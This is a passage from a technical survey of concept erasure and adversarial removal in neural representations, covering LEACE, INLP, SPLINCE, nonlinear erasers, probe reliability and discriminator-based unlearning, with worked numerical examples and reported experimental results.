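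The remaining step goes from zero cross-covariance back to equal means. Since E[ZX] = p E[X | Z = 1],

Cov(X, Z) = p (E[X | Z = 1] − E[X])

If the left side is zero and p is not, the inputs with the property have the same mean as all the inputs, and therefore so do the inputs without it. *LEACE* proves the same equivalence for any number of classes.

### The formula and an example

Suppose an edit has the form r(x) = Ax + b, with A a matrix and b a vector. It changes the cross-covariance to A Cov(X, Z), so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when A maps Cov(X, Z) to zero. Many matrices do, including the zero matrix, which destroys everything. LEACE picks the edit that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance:

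r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

The symbols have these meanings:

- E[X] is the average representation.
- W is the whitening matrix, the pseudoinverse of Σ^(1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates of X. After multiplication by W, every direction in which X varies has variance 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the direction of W Cov(X, Z), or onto the space that several such directions span if there are more than two classes.
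- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening.

For the four points, E[X] is zero and Cov(X, Z) is (0, ½). The matrix Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and W has rows (3, −1)/√5 and (−1, 2)/√5. Whitening turns Cov(X, Z) into a multiple of (−1, 2), so P projects onto that direction.

Whitening moves the point (1, 2) to (1, 3)/√5, and the projection of that point onto (−1, 2) is (−1, 2)/√5. Undoing the whitening turns this projection into (0, 1), and subtracting that from the original point leaves (1, 1). The same steps move (1, 0) to (1, 1), and both (−1, 0) and (−1, −2) to (−1, −1).

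Each class now consists of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so in this example no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can separate them. Every point has moved a distance of 1, so the average squared change is 1. Deleting the second coordinate would make it 2. LEACE changes the points less because it can keep the part of the second coordinate that is predictable from the first, which is unrelated to the property.

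The erasure is complete here only because of the particular four points. In the earlier example, X = (a, az), the class means are already equal, so LEACE would leave X unchanged and a nonlinear classifier could still recover z.

### Gender in biographies

Researchers usually test these methods on a large collection of short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's profession and gender. They run each biography through a frozen BERT and take one vector from the last layer. In the R-LACE experiments, a linear classifier predicted gender from this vector with 99.3% accuracy before any erasure. Deleting 100 directions with INLP lowered that to 53.2%, but it also lowered profession accuracy from 79.1% to 71.9%. R-LACE lowered gender accuracy to 52.5% by deleting one direction, and left profession accuracy at 78.9%. LEACE also lowers gender accuracy to chance by deleting one direction,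 and it is about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

*LEACE* also reports how erasing gender affects a classifier that predicts professions. It measures the true-positive-rate gap: the difference between the shares of women and men in each profession whom the classifier labels correctly, combined across professions as a root mean square. Erasure lowered the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting undid about two thirds of the improvement, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those vectors.

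This is probably because linear guardedness applies to all the biographies together, whereas the gap compares men and women within one profession. *Null It Out* had already warned that a data set can be guarded as a whole while gender remains predictable within a profession such as nursing. Its remedy was to train the classifier in each round of INLP on people from one randomly chosen profession.

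The conflict that He and colleagues proved for chest tubes and diagnoses also arises for gender and profession. Suppose half the women in a data set are nurses but only a tenth of the men, and that a linear score for "nurse" is one point higher on average for nurses than for other people of the same gender. This difference raises the women's average by 0.5 points and the men's by 0.1. Linear guardedness makes the two averages equal, so women must score 0.4 points lower on average than men who do the same job. If the score carries any information about profession, the only alternative is for it to separate nurses from others by different amounts in the two genders. This explains why equal means over the whole data set cannot guarantee equal treatment within a profession. The argument does not predict the figure of 0.158, because true-positive rates also depend on how the scores for different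 professions compare.

*LEACE*'s proof therefore does not in itself show that a model's decisions have stopped relying on the erased concept. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, makes the same point about removing a concept linearly.

### Leakage within a diagnosis

The chest X-rays in He et al. are an extreme case of such a correlation. The hospital wants to hide chest tubes but not pneumothorax, yet about 88% of the images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

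He and colleagues measured leakage as the probability that a classifier scores a random image with a tube higher than a random image without one, so 0.5 is chance. The diagnosis alone gives 0.886. After LEACE, the best attack reached 0.804 across all patients. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attack reached 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure, and a linear attack reached 0.606.

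Privacy improved only slightly, while linear classifiers became much worse at detecting pneumothorax. On the same scale, a linear classifier's score fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. The information about the diagnosis was evidently still there, in a form that a linear classifier could no longer use.

He and colleagues also tried a variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the groups' means within each diagnosis but lets them differ overall. It brought the linear pneumothorax classifier back up to 0.865, while leakage within a diagnosis stayed about the same at 0.767. Neither version stopped nonlinear attacks.

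A cruder method subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube. It made tubes easier for a neural network to detect within a diagnosis, by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited representations. Most of that average difference comes from pneumothorax, so subtracting it only from the images with a tube distinguishes them from other images with the same diagnosis.

In their tests on photographs of faces, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the proof requires. On new faces, linear classifiers scored 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, because the means estimated from one sample do not exactly match those of another. Neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903 on the same new faces.

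### Keeping what the task needs

When an unwanted property correlates with the task, erasing the property also damages task information. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address this by adding a second condition to LEACE. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), makes the cross-covariance between the representations and the unwanted property zero while leaving their covariance with the task label unchanged. It uses the edit that changes the representations least among those that meet both conditions.

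They also prove that this makes no difference to a linear classifier fitted afterwards from scratch, without any penalty on large weights. SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same direction and differ only in where they place what remains, so an invertible linear map turns one result into the other. In the example with four points, deleting the second coordinate leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while LEACE leaves (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A new classifier can use either pair equally well, but a frozen later layer, with weights fitted to the original vectors, would respond to them differently.

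Language models usually fall into the frozen case. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models unfinished sentences about people in various jobs and measured what affected the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a job's male stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59. A one-unit rise in a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress", multiplied them by 15.71. The stereotype and factual factors were 0.85 and 12.14 after LEACE, and 0.79 and 24.27 after SPLINCE. A factor of 1 means no effect, so both methods nearly eliminated the effect of the stereotype. But SPLINCE also strengthened the factual association well beyond its original level, so preserving a covariance evidently does not guarantee that behaviour is preserved. In Llama 3 8B, the factual factor fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLINCE and to 7.68 with LEACE.

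Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, train a transformation that disentangles the unwanted concept from the task before applying an existing eraser. This raised accuracy in the worst-served group by about 22 percentage points on average, with a similar amount of leakage.

The conflict that He and colleagues describe also applies to SPLINCE. If the property and the task are correlated, keeping the linear task signal leaves the property linearly readable within at least one task class.

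### Erasing a concept to see whether a model uses it

A probe can show that a representation contains a property, but not that the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether the model does. The method erases the property at one layer, runs the rest of the network as usual and measures how much the predictions worsen. The result is informative only if the eraser removes little else.

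*LEACE* repeats the original experiments, which used INLP, on BERT with part of speech as the property to erase. There are 18 categories, so each round of INLP deletes 18 dimensions. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance. LEACE deletes 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of categories, because the category indicators always add up to 1.

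INLP and LEACE led to different conclusions about which layers of BERT depend most on part-of-speech information. Erasing it with INLP hurt BERT's ability to fill in missing words most at layer 6, while erasing it with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and hurt most at layer 11. Linear probes detect parts of speech best at earlier layers, so a property may be easiest to detect where the model hardly depends on it.

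After an edit at one layer, later layers might still recompute the property, for instance from a nonlinear trace like the one in (a, az). Concept scrubbing therefore applies LEACE at every layer. It fits the formula at the first layer, edits the representations, passes them to the next layer and fits the formula again there. Fitting all the layers in advance on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes what the later layers receive.

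*LEACE* reports concept scrubbing of parts of speech in Meta's LLaMA models and EleutherAI's Pythia models. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. One control deletes a random subspace of the same size. SAL, an older method, deletes the same covariance directions without adjusting for correlations between coordinates. The last column gives the score of a predictor that uses only the overall frequency of each word or word fragment.

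| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random deletion has almost no effect, which is good evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Using SAL alone would have led to a large overestimate of how much LLaMA depends on parts of speech. After LEACE, the two Pythia models do worse than a predictor that ignores context altogether. Losing parts of speech alone seems unlikely to make a model that bad, so LEACE probably causes damage of its own when it runs at every layer. In early experiments it made the vectors in some layers grow without limit, and the researchers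 had to blend it with SAL's projection to prevent this.

*LEACE* calls for tests on narrower concepts, and *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) runs such tests on BERT. It measures how much the distance between two nearly identical sentences shrinks when LEACE erases the one concept in which they differ. Erasing negation shrank the distance by about 3% at layer 3 and 10% at layer 11, while random erasure had almost no effect. Erasing negation at layer 6 also lowered accuracy on a behavioural test from 59% to 45.7%. The edit was only partly specific to its target, passing 8 of 11 checks.

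### The weights after erasure

All of these results describe a model with the erasure step in place. In concept scrubbing, the layers that compute parts of speech keep their original weights, and the added operations remove the result each time. The information is therefore absent from the representation only for linear classifiers, and only while these operations run. A person with access to the model's files can remove the operations without any training.

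In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) study activation steering, a common way to control generative models by changing their internal representations as they run. To erase a concept, steering subtracts each representation's component along the difference between the average representations with and without that concept. They prove that this is LEACE in the special case where the representations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. They also point out that at suitable layers one can multiply the edit into an existing weight matrix, so the model runs no slower.

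Nobody can then switch the edit off by skipping a step, because the matrix no longer passes on the deleted direction. But the edit changes very little of the network, and the earlier layers still compute whatever they computed about the concept before.

### Nonlinear erasure

The proofs cover only linear classifiers, so the neural networks that recovered gender after INLP and R-LACE did not contradict them. An obvious next step is to expand the representation so that a linear method can handle nonlinear patterns. For (a, az), one could add the product of the two coordinates as a third. That product is z, so a linear eraser would remove it.

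A kernel is a similarity function that performs such an expansion implicitly. A polynomial kernel of degree 2, for example, turns two coordinates into six features, including their squares and their product. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) played the R-LACE game in these expanded spaces. They first showed that after linear erasure of gender from GloVe and BERT representations, a classifier with a kernel recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy. Erasure in the expanded space protected against classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender.

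*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) explains the failure. A linear eraser in an expanded space defends only against linear classifiers in that space, so a nonlinear classifier may still recover the property from the same features. Obliviator instead aims to make the representation statistically independent of the property, by minimising a measure of dependence that, for suitable kernels, is zero only if the two are independent.

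Other methods target nonlinear probes directly. *MANCE* (2026) describes one called IGBP, which repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the representations towards its decision boundary, where its predictions are least certain. This is INLP's procedure with a stronger classifier. MANCE itself adds to existing erasers by keeping the edited vectors close to ones the network naturally produces, which reduces damage to other information.

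*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that earlier nonlinear methods give few guarantees that the erasure is complete. Its method trains an encoder to produce a version of the representation independent of the concept, and a decoder to reconstruct the original from that version plus the concept's value. If both succeed, no classifier of any kind can recover the concept from the encoded version. Giving the decoder a different value changes the concept, for example from one gender to the other. The decoder's weights must therefore store how the concept alters a representation, even though the encoded version contains nothing about it. The guarantee also depends on training having achieved independence, which is as hard to verify from samples as it is from a discriminator's failure.

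*LEACE* conjectures that erasing a concept against all nonlinear classifiers is intractable in general, unless one knows in detail how the data arose or is willing to destroy the representation. Erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and a representation could in principle hold the concept in encrypted form. The newer methods do not refute this, because the conjecture is about the worst case and networks trained on ordinary data may never encode a concept in a form that is so hard to extract.

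A representation can be perfectly independent of a concept and still reveal it to someone who has other information. He and colleagues give an example in which having a chest tube and having pneumothorax are independent, each is true half the time, and a representation stores only whether the two answers agree. The representation is independent of the chest tube, so no classifier could use it alone to predict the tube better than chance. But a doctor who also knew the diagnosis could always work out from it whether the patient had a tube.

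## Experiments that train a new classifier after removal

Adversarial removal trains a network to do its task while making a discriminator fail to predict some property from the network's representations. Unlike LEACE, it has no theorem that guarantees the result, so researchers usually check it by training a new classifier on the frozen network's representations. In most of the experiments below, the property is a person's race, gender or age, but the training works the same way when the property is whether a prompt is forbidden.

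### Adversarial removal and gradient reversal

In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trained an encoder (a network that turns an input into a representation) to hide a sensitive attribute from a discriminator. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. In one experiment, they overlaid text on photographs of faces and trained a network to output pictures that a discriminator could not tell from photographs without text. The network never saw the same photograph both with and without text. It learned to obscure the text, and the discriminator could no longer tell the two kinds of picture apart well, although zooming in revealed flaws.

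The standard way to run this kind of training comes from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They wanted a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as plain handwritten digits, to work on another kind for which they had no labels, such as digits blended into colour photographs. Write h for the encoder, c for the classifier that does the task, D for the discriminator, y for the task label and z for the property to hide, which in their case was the kind of image. The joint objective is

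E(h, c, D) = Σ L(c(h(x)), y) − λ Σ L(D(h(x)), z)

L is a loss that is high when a prediction is wrong. The first sum covers the examples with task labels, and the second covers all examples. Training changes h and c to lower E, and D to raise it. The discriminator's loss has a minus sign in E, so changing D to raise E lowers that loss. λ sets the weight given to hiding z relative to doing the task well.

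Ordinary training software lowers one loss for all networks together, which would make the encoder help the discriminator. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore put a gradient-reversal layer between the two. It passes the representation on unchanged, but when the training signal travels back from the discriminator to the encoder, it multiplies that signal by −λ. With a step size of μ, the encoder's weights θ then change by the rule

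θ ← θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_disc/∂θ)

so each step makes the task easier and the discriminator's job harder. Accuracy on the digits in photographs rose from 57.5% to 81.5%.

For that purpose, the two kinds of image only had to become similar enough for one classifier to handle both, so a small remaining difference did little harm. When the purpose is removal, that difference is what matters. Ganin and Lempitsky pointed out that the discriminator's loss measures the difference only if the discriminator is optimally trained, and that the distributions it compares keep changing during training.

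### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether a discriminator's failure to predict an attribute shows that the attribute has been removed. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, and it turned each tweet into a vector of 300 numbers. They used the vector to predict either whether the tweet's emoji had been positive or negative ("sentiment") or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. A discriminator with one hidden layer tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same vector, and gradient reversal trained the encoder to prevent this.

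An earlier method had inferred the race labels for a collection of 59.2 million tweets from each user's location and choice of words. These labels mark dialect, African-American or Standard American English, rather than race itself. The gender and age labels came from a manual check of 436 Twitter users. Each data set had about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, and the researchers balanced it so that guessing the attribute would be right half the time, whatever the task label.

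After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its vectors, with the same design as the discriminator and the same training and test tweets. They considered this the hardest case for the fresh classifier because the encoder had been trained to remove the forbidden information from those tweets' vectors. When the encoder was trained to predict sentiment and hide race, the discriminator predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 passes through the data, and the fresh classifier with 56.0%. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the fresh classifier reached 59.7%.

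The table gives percentages for all four combinations, without and with a discriminator during training.

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, without | Task accuracy, with | Fresh classifier, without | Fresh classifier, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

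The amount of information removed varied a great deal across the four encoders, but the discriminators' accuracy didn't show this because it was close to chance for all of them. For sentiment and race, the new classifier's lead over chance fell by more than half, from 14.5 points to 6. For gender it fell only from 10.1 points to 8.5.

A classifier with 56% accuracy gives only weak evidence about any one tweet. Far more information can remain after adversarial training. In the BERT experiment reported with R-LACE, newly trained classifiers recovered gender almost perfectly from an encoder whose discriminator performed near chance.

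### Stronger discriminators

Elazar and Goldberg tried to close the gap by enlarging the discriminator from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000. This did not help on sentiment and race, where the fresh classifier still scored between 56.2% and 58.1%. Larger discriminators did help with gender, where the best one lowered the fresh classifier's score from 58.5% to 55.4%.

Raising λ was no more reliable. On sentiment and race, a λ of 3 left more information than the default of 1, and with a λ of 5 the encoder did not learn the task.

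Training against several discriminators with different random starting weights worked best. With five, the fresh classifier's accuracy on sentiment and race fell to 54.8%, and on gender to 54.1%. Adding discriminators did not always help, since two gave 57.4% on race, which is worse than one. It also made training less stable. With five, sentiment accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten, the encoder never learned the task.

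In a harder version of the experiment, 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group, and 80% of the tweets with the other sentiment came from the other group. The fresh classifier still trained on balanced data, so it could not predict race well from sentiment alone. It scored 73.5% when the original model was trained without a discriminator, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Every larger discriminator did worse than the standard one.

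These results partly support adversarial removal. It reduces how much forbidden content a new classifier can recover, and the right discriminators reduce this further, but the discriminators' own accuracy would not have shown which ones to choose. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), which proposes a more stable form of the training, also warns that a strong classifier may still recover what a weak discriminator missed.

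### Why the discriminator failed

Elazar and Goldberg first suspected overfitting. The encoder and discriminator might have learned to remove the forbidden information from the encodings of the training tweets but not from those of new tweets. To test this, they trained fresh classifiers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. If overfitting had been the cause, these classifiers should have scored about 50%. They scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the information was still present even in the encodings of tweets used to train the discriminator.

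The discriminator's size cannot be the explanation either, because the fresh classifier had the same design and size. The main difference is that the fresh classifier learned from a frozen encoder, while the discriminator learned from one that changed at every step. The theory requires the discriminator to reach its best response before the encoder changes again. Edwards and Storkey call this "unrealistic" and instead alternate single steps, which they describe as a heuristic with no guarantee of convergence.

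A very small model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the representation is a single number, m for one group and −m for the other, and the discriminator multiplies it by a weight w and guesses the group from the sign of the result. With the usual logistic loss and λ = 1, each step of size μ changes the two numbers as follows:

w ← w + μsm  and  m ← m − μsw

Both rules use the same s, a number between 0 and 1. If w and m both start positive, m falls until it turns negative. The discriminator then misclassifies everybody, so w falls too and eventually turns negative, after which m rises again. With very small steps, w² + m² stays constant, so the pair moves in a circle forever.

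If the circle is small, the discriminator classifies everyone correctly for half of each round and incorrectly for the other half, so its accuracy averages about 50%. But m is zero only at two instants in each round. If researchers freeze the encoder at almost any moment, a new classifier trained on its output will separate the groups perfectly.

A real encoder has many coordinates and a task to learn, so its discriminator's accuracy need not swing between 0% and 100%. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the accuracy fluctuated around 50%, which is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. They also tried giving the discriminator a head start and restarting it from random weights at intervals, and neither worked better than their other methods. These attempts do not settle whether the explanation is right, because the encoder kept changing afterwards in both cases. A more direct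 test would train the discriminator to convergence after every small change in the encoder, but this would take much more computation.

The encoder can only remove information that the discriminator's training signal identifies. Edwards and Storkey note that this signal is uninformative when the discriminator is too poor, and weak when it is too good. A discriminator that falls behind as the encoder changes can therefore leave information in place for a long time. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the discriminator when its accuracy rose above about 90% and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped.

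### Do the results hold for new samples?

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar himself, made the strongest challenge to the 2018 findings. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, they argued that the new classifiers for gender and age had learned quirks of one collection of tweets. A word can be associated with one gender in a particular sample by chance, and relying on that word raises a classifier's accuracy when it is tested on the same sample.

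They repeated the experiment and then tested the classifiers on separately collected tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. On the original collection, the classifiers for the adversarially trained encoders scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On five new samples, the gender scores were between 48.3% and 52.6%. Of the three new samples used for age, two gave scores of almost exactly 50%, and blogs gave 55.1%.

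The same happened with an encoder trained only to detect mentions, without a discriminator. It gave 67.9% for age on the original collection but no more than 51.0% on the new ones. This encoder seems to have held little general information about age or gender to begin with. If so, the gender and age experiments are weaker evidence about whether adversarial training can remove such information than they first appeared.

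Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the evidence that information survived removal is stronger. Dialect shows in vocabulary and grammar, and a network trained directly to predict the race label scored 83.9%, against 67.7% for gender. The 59.7% score on unseen tweets also suggests that the classifier learned more than quirks of its training set, although those tweets came from the same large corpus. Unlearning studies should test a fresh classifier on forbidden and benign material from a separate source, because otherwise it may tell the two apart by incidental differences in how researchers gathered them.

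### When a probe relies on the wrong feature

Real data sets are rarely balanced like Elazar and Goldberg's. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that when the property to remove is correlated with the task, a classifier can rely on task features to predict the property even if it could predict it without them.

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, (m, p), where m reflects a person's profession and p their gender. Two women have the representations (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two men have (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The sign of p identifies everyone's gender correctly. A maximum-margin classifier chooses the dividing line that is as far as possible from the nearest point. A line based on p alone is at a distance of 1 from the nearest points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A line based on m + p is √2, or about 1.41, from all four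 points. The maximum-margin classifier therefore gives profession as much weight as gender, with no gain in accuracy.

The lemma generalises this to cases where the concept coordinates separate the classes perfectly and the task coordinates separate the points nearest to the dividing line that uses the concept alone. Tilting that line slightly towards the task coordinates moves it away from the nearest points, and the other points are far enough away to stay outside the original margin. The maximum-margin line must therefore give the task coordinates some weight. The proof concerns maximum-margin training, but a linear classifier trained with the ordinary logistic loss approaches the same line if it trains long enough on separable data.

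INLP deletes whatever direction its probe uses, so it then damages the task. In the example, it deletes the direction (1, 1), which changes the first coordinate to (m − p)/2. The woman at (1, 1) and the man at (1, −3) both had a value of 1 for profession, but now have 0 and 2. A frozen profession classifier that ignored gender before the removal depends on it afterwards. Later rounds cannot repair this, since no projection can restore what an earlier one deleted.

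Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways. LEACE does not use a probe, and it does much better on these four points. It turns (m, p) into (m, −m), which leaves profession untouched and gives both genders the same two vectors. The damage here comes from relying on the probe's direction, and erasure can avoid it. If profession and gender were correlated across the whole sample, LEACE would have to alter m as well.

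The result for adversarial removal is more relevant to discriminators in general. Take four other people, described by (m, p), with (1, 1) and (3, −1) in one profession and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) in the other. A positive p again means a woman. The encoder has to compress each pair into one number from which a classifier can predict the profession. It could output m alone or (m + p)/√2, which also uses gender. In either case, a discriminator that predicts gender from the sign of the number is right about two of the four people. But (m + p)/√2 puts everyone 1.41 from the point dividing the professions, while m puts the nearest people 1 away, so training to predict profession favours the encoder that uses gender.

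No discriminator of any kind could beat chance on these four people with that second encoder, because the encoder gives the man and the woman in each profession the same number. The encoder still uses gender, since changing p from 1 to −1 for the first person moves her number from 1.41 to 0. Kumar and colleagues prove that such an encoder exists whenever certain conditions hold, and that the joint objective prefers it under further conditions. They assume linear layers on top of a frozen representation that already keeps the task and the concept in separate coordinates, but real networks seldom separate them this way.

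### Experiments with correlated concepts

To see whether the failures occur without these assumptions, Kumar and colleagues ran both kinds of removal on four data sets. Three were real, and for these they used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT:

- In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove is the presence of negation words such as "never".
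- In Twitter-PAN16, the task is to detect mentions and the concept is gender.
- In Twitter-AAE, the task is to predict sentiment and the concept is race.
- In an artificial data set, the task is to detect number words such as "fifteen" and the concept is the length of the text.

They varied κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the concept label agree, from 0.5 (no correlation) upwards. They measured how much a classifier uses the concept by its accuracy on the minority of examples where the two labels disagree. If a classifier that ignores the concept gets 80% of those right and the classifier under test gets 60%, the "spuriousness score" is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25.

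The test of INLP started from classifiers trained not to use the concept, so removal should not have affected them. On the artificial data, task accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation. On MultiNLI it fell to chance at every level except κ = 0.5, and on the two Twitter sets it fell below 60% in the correlated cases. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because by the time accuracy dropped at κ = 0.8 on the artificial data, changing the length of a text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before removal began. Retraining the task classifier after each round reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8.

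Adversarial removal did less damage but also achieved little. It lowered the spuriousness score on MultiNLI, though not close to zero, and made no significant difference on the two Twitter sets. None of the λ values tried, from 0.00001 to 2, brought the score to zero. On the artificial data with noisy labels, adversarial training produced a classifier that used length, although ordinary training produced one that ignored it. On both the artificial data and MultiNLI, adversarial training also caused a classifier that did not use the concept to start using it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem on the artificial data.

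The discriminator's accuracy could not have shown whether the concept had been removed. If contradiction and negation agree in 80% of examples, a representation that contains only task information still predicts negation with 80% accuracy. In the experiments, the discriminator's accuracy levelled off near such a value instead of falling to 50%. At that level, the concept's own features may be gone, or they may remain and add nothing to the accuracy. Lowering the accuracy to 50% would require removing task information as well.

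### Readable information and information in use

A high score for a new classifier is ambiguous for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues trained probes on representations that lacked the concept's own features. Without correlation the probes scored about 50%, the chance level, but their accuracy rose with the correlation κ because they used the task features. This objection does not apply to Elazar and Goldberg's main results, since race and sentiment were independent in their balanced data. A classifier that separates forbidden prompts from benign ones in an unlearned model could easily be using correlated features too, for instance if most of the forbidden prompts are about chemistry and most of the benign ones are not.

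Even when the new classifier detects the right feature, the model may not use that feature. Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, like any probing result, shows only that race could be predicted from the encoder's final vector, though they suggested that a classifier's decisions "likely condition on" the attributes that its representations reveal. Kumar and colleagues make this criticism explicitly, and their spuriousness score measures how much a model relies on a concept rather than how well the concept can be predicted. When a researcher can edit the concept in the input, as with text length in the artificial data, the change in the model's output measures reliance more directly. On that data, the spuriousness score and the change in output had a correlation of 0.83 with a little label noise and 0.95 with more.

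Information that remains in the vectors counts against a claim of removal even if the model doesn't use it. A later layer that now ignores race could start using it after further training, and anyone who obtains the vectors can train their own classifier to look for race.

### A test on recent language models

Both studies used older models, LSTMs and RoBERTa, rather than a modern large language model. A closer case is *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which examines the privacy of vectors that language models export when they summarise text. One experiment used adversarial training with a two-layer discriminator to stop the vector for the last word or word fragment from revealing patients' gender, as recorded in their health records. Gender became harder to recover and the summaries stayed about as good, but a newly trained logistic regression still predicted gender well above the 50% chance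 level.

The paper's reported runs gave the discriminator's objective a weight of only 0.015 or 0.030. A higher weight might have removed more information about gender, but possibly made the summaries worse. The discriminator's size does not explain why gender remained detectable, because a two-layer network can in principle detect anything that the fresh classifier, a logistic regression, can.

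## Membership tests of image classifiers unlearned with a discriminator

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. It often works because networks tend to make more confident predictions on their training examples than on new ones. Developers can therefore train a discriminator to tell a model's predictions on the forget set from its predictions on unseen examples, and train the model until the discriminator fails.

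*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) describes the test as a game. A challenger trains a model and then makes it unlearn some of the training examples. A coin toss decides whether the challenger picks one of those examples or a new one from the same source. An adversary receives the example and the unlearned model, and guesses whether the example was unlearned or new. The model passes if the adversary is right only half the time.

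A model can pass this test without losing any ability. Researchers usually run the test on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. A network retrained without a random tenth of the training photographs still classifies about 94% of the missing ones correctly, because it has learned what cats look like from the others. A good unlearning method should have the same result. Triantafillou and colleagues call this untraining, which aims to remove the traces of particular photographs while keeping the concept of a cat.

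### Matching sorted predictions

Chen, Huang and Wang (2021), in *Machine unlearning via GAN*, start with two copies of the trained classifier. One copy, M, stays frozen and makes predictions for 500 unseen images. The other, G, takes the role of the generator and makes predictions for the 500 images to be forgotten. Each prediction is a list of class probabilities. A function S sorts the list from largest to smallest, and the discriminator D gives the sorted list a score. The two networks take turns to lower their own losses:

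L(D) = −E_unseen[D(S(M(x)))] + E_forget[D(S(G(x)))] + c E[(‖∇D(v)‖ − 1)²]

L(G) = −α E_forget[D(S(G(x)))] + (1 − α) E_retain[ℓ(G(x), y)]

Here E is an average over the set named beside it, ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, and c and α are weights. Training D raises its scores for the unseen images and lowers them for the forget set. Training G raises D's scores for the forget set again, while the last term preserves accuracy on the retain set. That term needs only a small part of the retain set, such as 1%.

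This is a Wasserstein discriminator, which outputs a score, not a probability. The difference between its average scores on the two sets estimates how far the predictions in one set would have to move to match those in the other. The estimate is valid only if D's score does not change too steeply, so the third term in L(D) pushes the score's slope towards 1 at points v between the two sets. Chen and colleagues chose this design because an ordinary discriminator can leave the generator with almost no training signal.

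The paper explains the sorting with a two-class example. Suppose the model predicts (0.91, 0.09) for an image to be forgotten, which belongs to class 1, and (0.45, 0.55) for an unseen image from class 2. Matching the unsorted lists could move the first prediction to about (0.43, 0.57), which has suitably low confidence but is wrong. Sorting changes the unseen image's prediction to (0.55, 0.45), which the model can match with (0.57, 0.43), a prediction that has low confidence but is still correct.

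Sorting also removes from the discriminator's input any indication of whether a prediction is correct. A retrained model misclassifies some of the forgotten images. An unlearned model could classify all of them correctly, with suitably low confidence, and the discriminator would not detect the difference.

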